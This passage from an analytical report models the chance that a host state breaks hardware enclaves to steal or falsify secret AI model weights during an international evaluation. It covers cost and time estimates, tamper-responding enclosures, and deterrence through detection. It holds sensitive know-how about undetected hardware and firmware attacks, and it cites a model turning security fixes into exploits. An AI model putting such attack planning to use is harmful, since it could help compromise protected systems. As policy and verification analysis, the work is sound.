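Nobody has measured s or τ. The earlier example of a state's stock of secret flaws gives some support for s = 0.3. If discoveries are independent, a state with an average stock of 0.33 flaws has at least one with probability 1 − exp(−0.33), or 28%. If flaws last as long as those RAND studied, the average stock is 2.3 and the probability is 90%. So s = 0.3 is fairly optimistic for the relying state, even before counting physical attacks.

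A τ of two years is the same kind of guess. It is longer than the six to nine months Tarnovsky reportedly needed for a much simpler chip, which leaves some room for failed projects that nobody reports.

For today's servers, s is close to 1 because the host state can already rehearse published attacks that have no patch. The chance of a break is therefore close to 100% on the first day, so shortening the lead time hardly helps.

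### Why the rate is unlikely to be constant

The formula assumes that a state without a method is equally likely to find one on any day. A real project needs time to buy equipment and study the chip before it can succeed. If every attack on the hardened enclave took at least three months to develop, a state without a method could not finish within 30 days, and the chance of a break would be 30% instead of 33%. Over a year it would be about 54%, assuming the average development time stays at two years.

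Progress could also be much faster for a short time after a vendor ships a fix that reveals the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The same work would probably be harder on an enclave, because enclave firmware is often closed and Firefox's source code is public. But the fix for Fabricked circulated for 139 days before AMD explained it, and during such a period τ could fall from years to weeks on any server without the fix.

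The estimate of τ is uncertain, which affects the chance of a break. If the relying state thinks τ is equally likely to be six months or ten years, averaging the two cases gives a 36% chance of a break within 30 days and 64% within a year. Both are higher than the original estimates, even though the average development time is now more than five years, because the six-month case accounts for most of the early breaks.

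A state can also shorten τ by spending more. Two teams working independently on different methods would halve τ in this model, although some steps, such as waiting for a practice chip to arrive, take just as long with more people.

### Which assumption matters most

The table varies both inputs for the hardened enclave. The range for s covers host states from one that probably has no stock of flaws to one that has a large stock.

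| | τ = 6 months | τ = 2 years | τ = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | | | |
| s = 0.1 | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| s = 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 31% |
| s = 0.9 | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| **One year** | | | |
| s = 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 19% |
| s = 0.3 | 91% | 57.5% | 37% |
| s = 0.9 | 99% | 94% | 91% |

For an evaluation with 30 days' notice, s affects the chance of a break more than τ does. With τ at two years, raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 raises that chance from 14% to 90%. With s at 0.3, shortening τ from ten years to six months raises it only from 31% to 41%. After about ten months τ has the larger effect, so development time matters more when the secrets must be protected for a year and the host state can still attack them.

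This is a problem for the relying state, which can influence L and perhaps τ but cannot observe s. It could lower s by choosing a newly released processor, which the host state would have had less time to study. However, flaws often carry over from one generation to the next, and independent researchers would also have had less time to find them. Choosing at random among several processor models shortly before the run would help if the host state had broken only some of them. If it had broken three of ten equally suitable models, s would be 0.3.

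### Cost and time for three targets

The estimates below are for a host state that has the server to itself and gets no help from the vendor. They again assume a salary of $200,000 a year. The probabilities for a current server assume s = 0.95 and τ = 3 months.

| Target | Cost of a first break | Development time | Main evidence | Chance within 30 days / one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current server | $50,000 to $1 million | 1 to 6 months, or none if the state has prepared | published attacks | 96% / over 99% |
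| Server with memory integrity and freshness | $500,000 to $12 million | 3 months to 3 years | flaw reviews, fault experiments, past cases | 33% / 57.5% |
| The same server in a tamper-responding enclosure | $4 million to $100 million, or the price of a firmware flaw | 1 to 5 years, or less with a firmware flaw | expert judgement and assumed laboratory budgets | at least 30% / 48% |

The first range has the best support. Two engineers reproducing a published interposer in a month would cost about $33,000, and six taking half a year would cost $600,000. Practice servers make up most of the remaining cost. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack once the attacker is at the machine, so nearly all the time goes into preparation.

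In the second case, fresh and randomised memory encryption blocks the methods used in TEE.fail and DDRop, so the host state has to find a flaw in the firmware or attack the chip. The low end of the cost range is the estimated labour cost of Google's review of TDX, and the high end is the earlier estimate for a whole laboratory working for three years. The FBI's iPhone method and the average US budget for breaking a commercial security product both fall near the bottom of this range. If a state failed three times for every success, each success would cost four times as much, or $2 million to $48 million. That is still far below the $1 billion budget that security planners assume for a leading state.

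The third range is the weakest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such an enclosure could work. A fine conductor winds through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical properties. Drilling or cutting changes the measurements, and the device then erases its keys. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when someone cuts the power.

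A variant derives the secret key from the physical properties of the wall, so damaging the wall also destroys the key. However, generating such a key can take seconds, and some attacks are faster. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate. The range in the table is therefore based on assumed amounts of effort. One laboratory with the earlier budget of $4 million a year might succeed in a year, or five laboratories might need five years.

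Nobody sells such an enclosure for a frontier AI server. Petrie and Aarne note that an NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to carry it out without giving an attacker a way in. They estimate that a dedicated project could deploy their wider system in two to four years if integration proved easy.

The enclosure lowers the chance of a break only slightly because it doesn't protect against firmware flaws. The last row assumes that the enclosure stops every physical attack, leaving only firmware flaws. If the host state finds one such flaw every three years and each lasts a year, as in the earlier example, s is 0.28 and τ is three years. The percentages are minimums because a real enclosure would have some weaknesses.

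Better firmware would help much more at that point. If the vendor removed unneeded features and outside reviewers checked the rest so thoroughly that the host state found a usable flaw only once in 15 years, the chance of a break within 30 days would fall to 7%, and the chance within a year to 12%. These percentages assume a perfect enclosure. Without one, the host state would go back to glitching or probing the chip.

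### Fear of detection

The estimates so far assume that the host state will use any method that works, but it may hold back if the relying state could catch it cheating. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe an attacker who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which they consider realistic in many political and diplomatic settings. A protocol meets their definition if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a deterrence factor between 0 and 1. The definition does not guarantee that cheating will fail.

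Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to rival states. Cheating stops paying when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

To use invented values, suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to the host state and its attack has a 90% chance of working, for an expected gain of $1.8 billion. If exposure would cost the state $10 billion in sanctions and lost agreements, an 18% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of detection were 1%, exposure would have to cost $180 billion. The price of the attack hardly matters here, because adding $12 million to it would lower the required chance of detection by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

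Fear of detection also lowers s, because the host state needs a method that both works and stays hidden. Almost any state could attach an interposer to a current server, but far fewer may have one that inspectors would miss when they opened the case. If the chance of already having a hidden method were 40% and developing one took two years on average, the chance of a break within 30 days would fall from 96% to 42%.

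The procedure must include a way to detect cheating. Aumann and Lindell reject a definition that only requires cheating to produce some observable difference, because the honest party might have no practical way to notice it. In their protocol, one party prepares two encrypted versions of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, so a cheater who corrupts one version is caught half the time. With ten versions and nine opened, the chance of detecting one corrupted version is 90%.

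Two states could do something similar with servers. The host would prepare ten identical machines, and the relying state would take apart nine chosen at random and use the tenth. A host that had altered one machine would have a 90% chance of being caught. At an assumed $400,000 per server, the nine inspected machines would cost $3.6 million if none could be used again. Guards from both states would have to watch the tenth machine from the draw until the end of the run, or the host could install its interposer after the draw.

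The host state can reduce its risk by practising in private. Cankaya notes that attackers can test their methods on replicas and use only the reliable ones. He still expects layers of detection to help, because each attempt must get past all of them. He also assumes physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, rather than seals or chip signatures alone.

An irregularity doesn't prove that the host state cheated, since a crash or a mismatched fingerprint could come from an attack, a software bug or a cosmic ray. A host that can blame every irregularity on a malfunction has less to fear from detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the relying state treats every malfunction as an attack. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate any alarm.

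*Calling Out Cheaters* describes a cryptographic method for two-party computation that gives an honest party who detects cheating a certificate that can convince outsiders. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a small chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, because a cheater would fear public exposure. An altered memory module comes with no such certificate. The host could claim that the relying state's inspectors had planted it, so both sides would need their own camera footage and an unbroken record of who had touched the machine.

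### Attacks that leave no trace

Deterrence fails when the chance of detection is close to zero, however severe the punishment. A state that exploits a secret firmware flaw may leave nothing for inspectors to find. A state that extracted the registered processor's attestation key before the relying state first saw the processor might have removed the extraction equipment months earlier. Decrypting a recording in a laboratory produces no evidence at the evaluation site.

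Petrie and Aarne recommend seals and other tamper-evident measures where inspectors can examine the hardware and misuse doesn't have to be prevented immediately. With a secret model, misuse does have to be prevented immediately, so the relying state would need an enclosure that erases the keys before the host state can reach them, or guards who can stop the run.

Detection years later might still deter a government that expects defectors or leaks, but the host state's risk of exposure depends on how it uses the secrets. If it releases a copy of the model or sells access to it, the owner may recognise it. If it forges a score, the model's later behaviour may contradict the result. A state that only studies the weights in secret and uses what it learns in its own models might never be detected.
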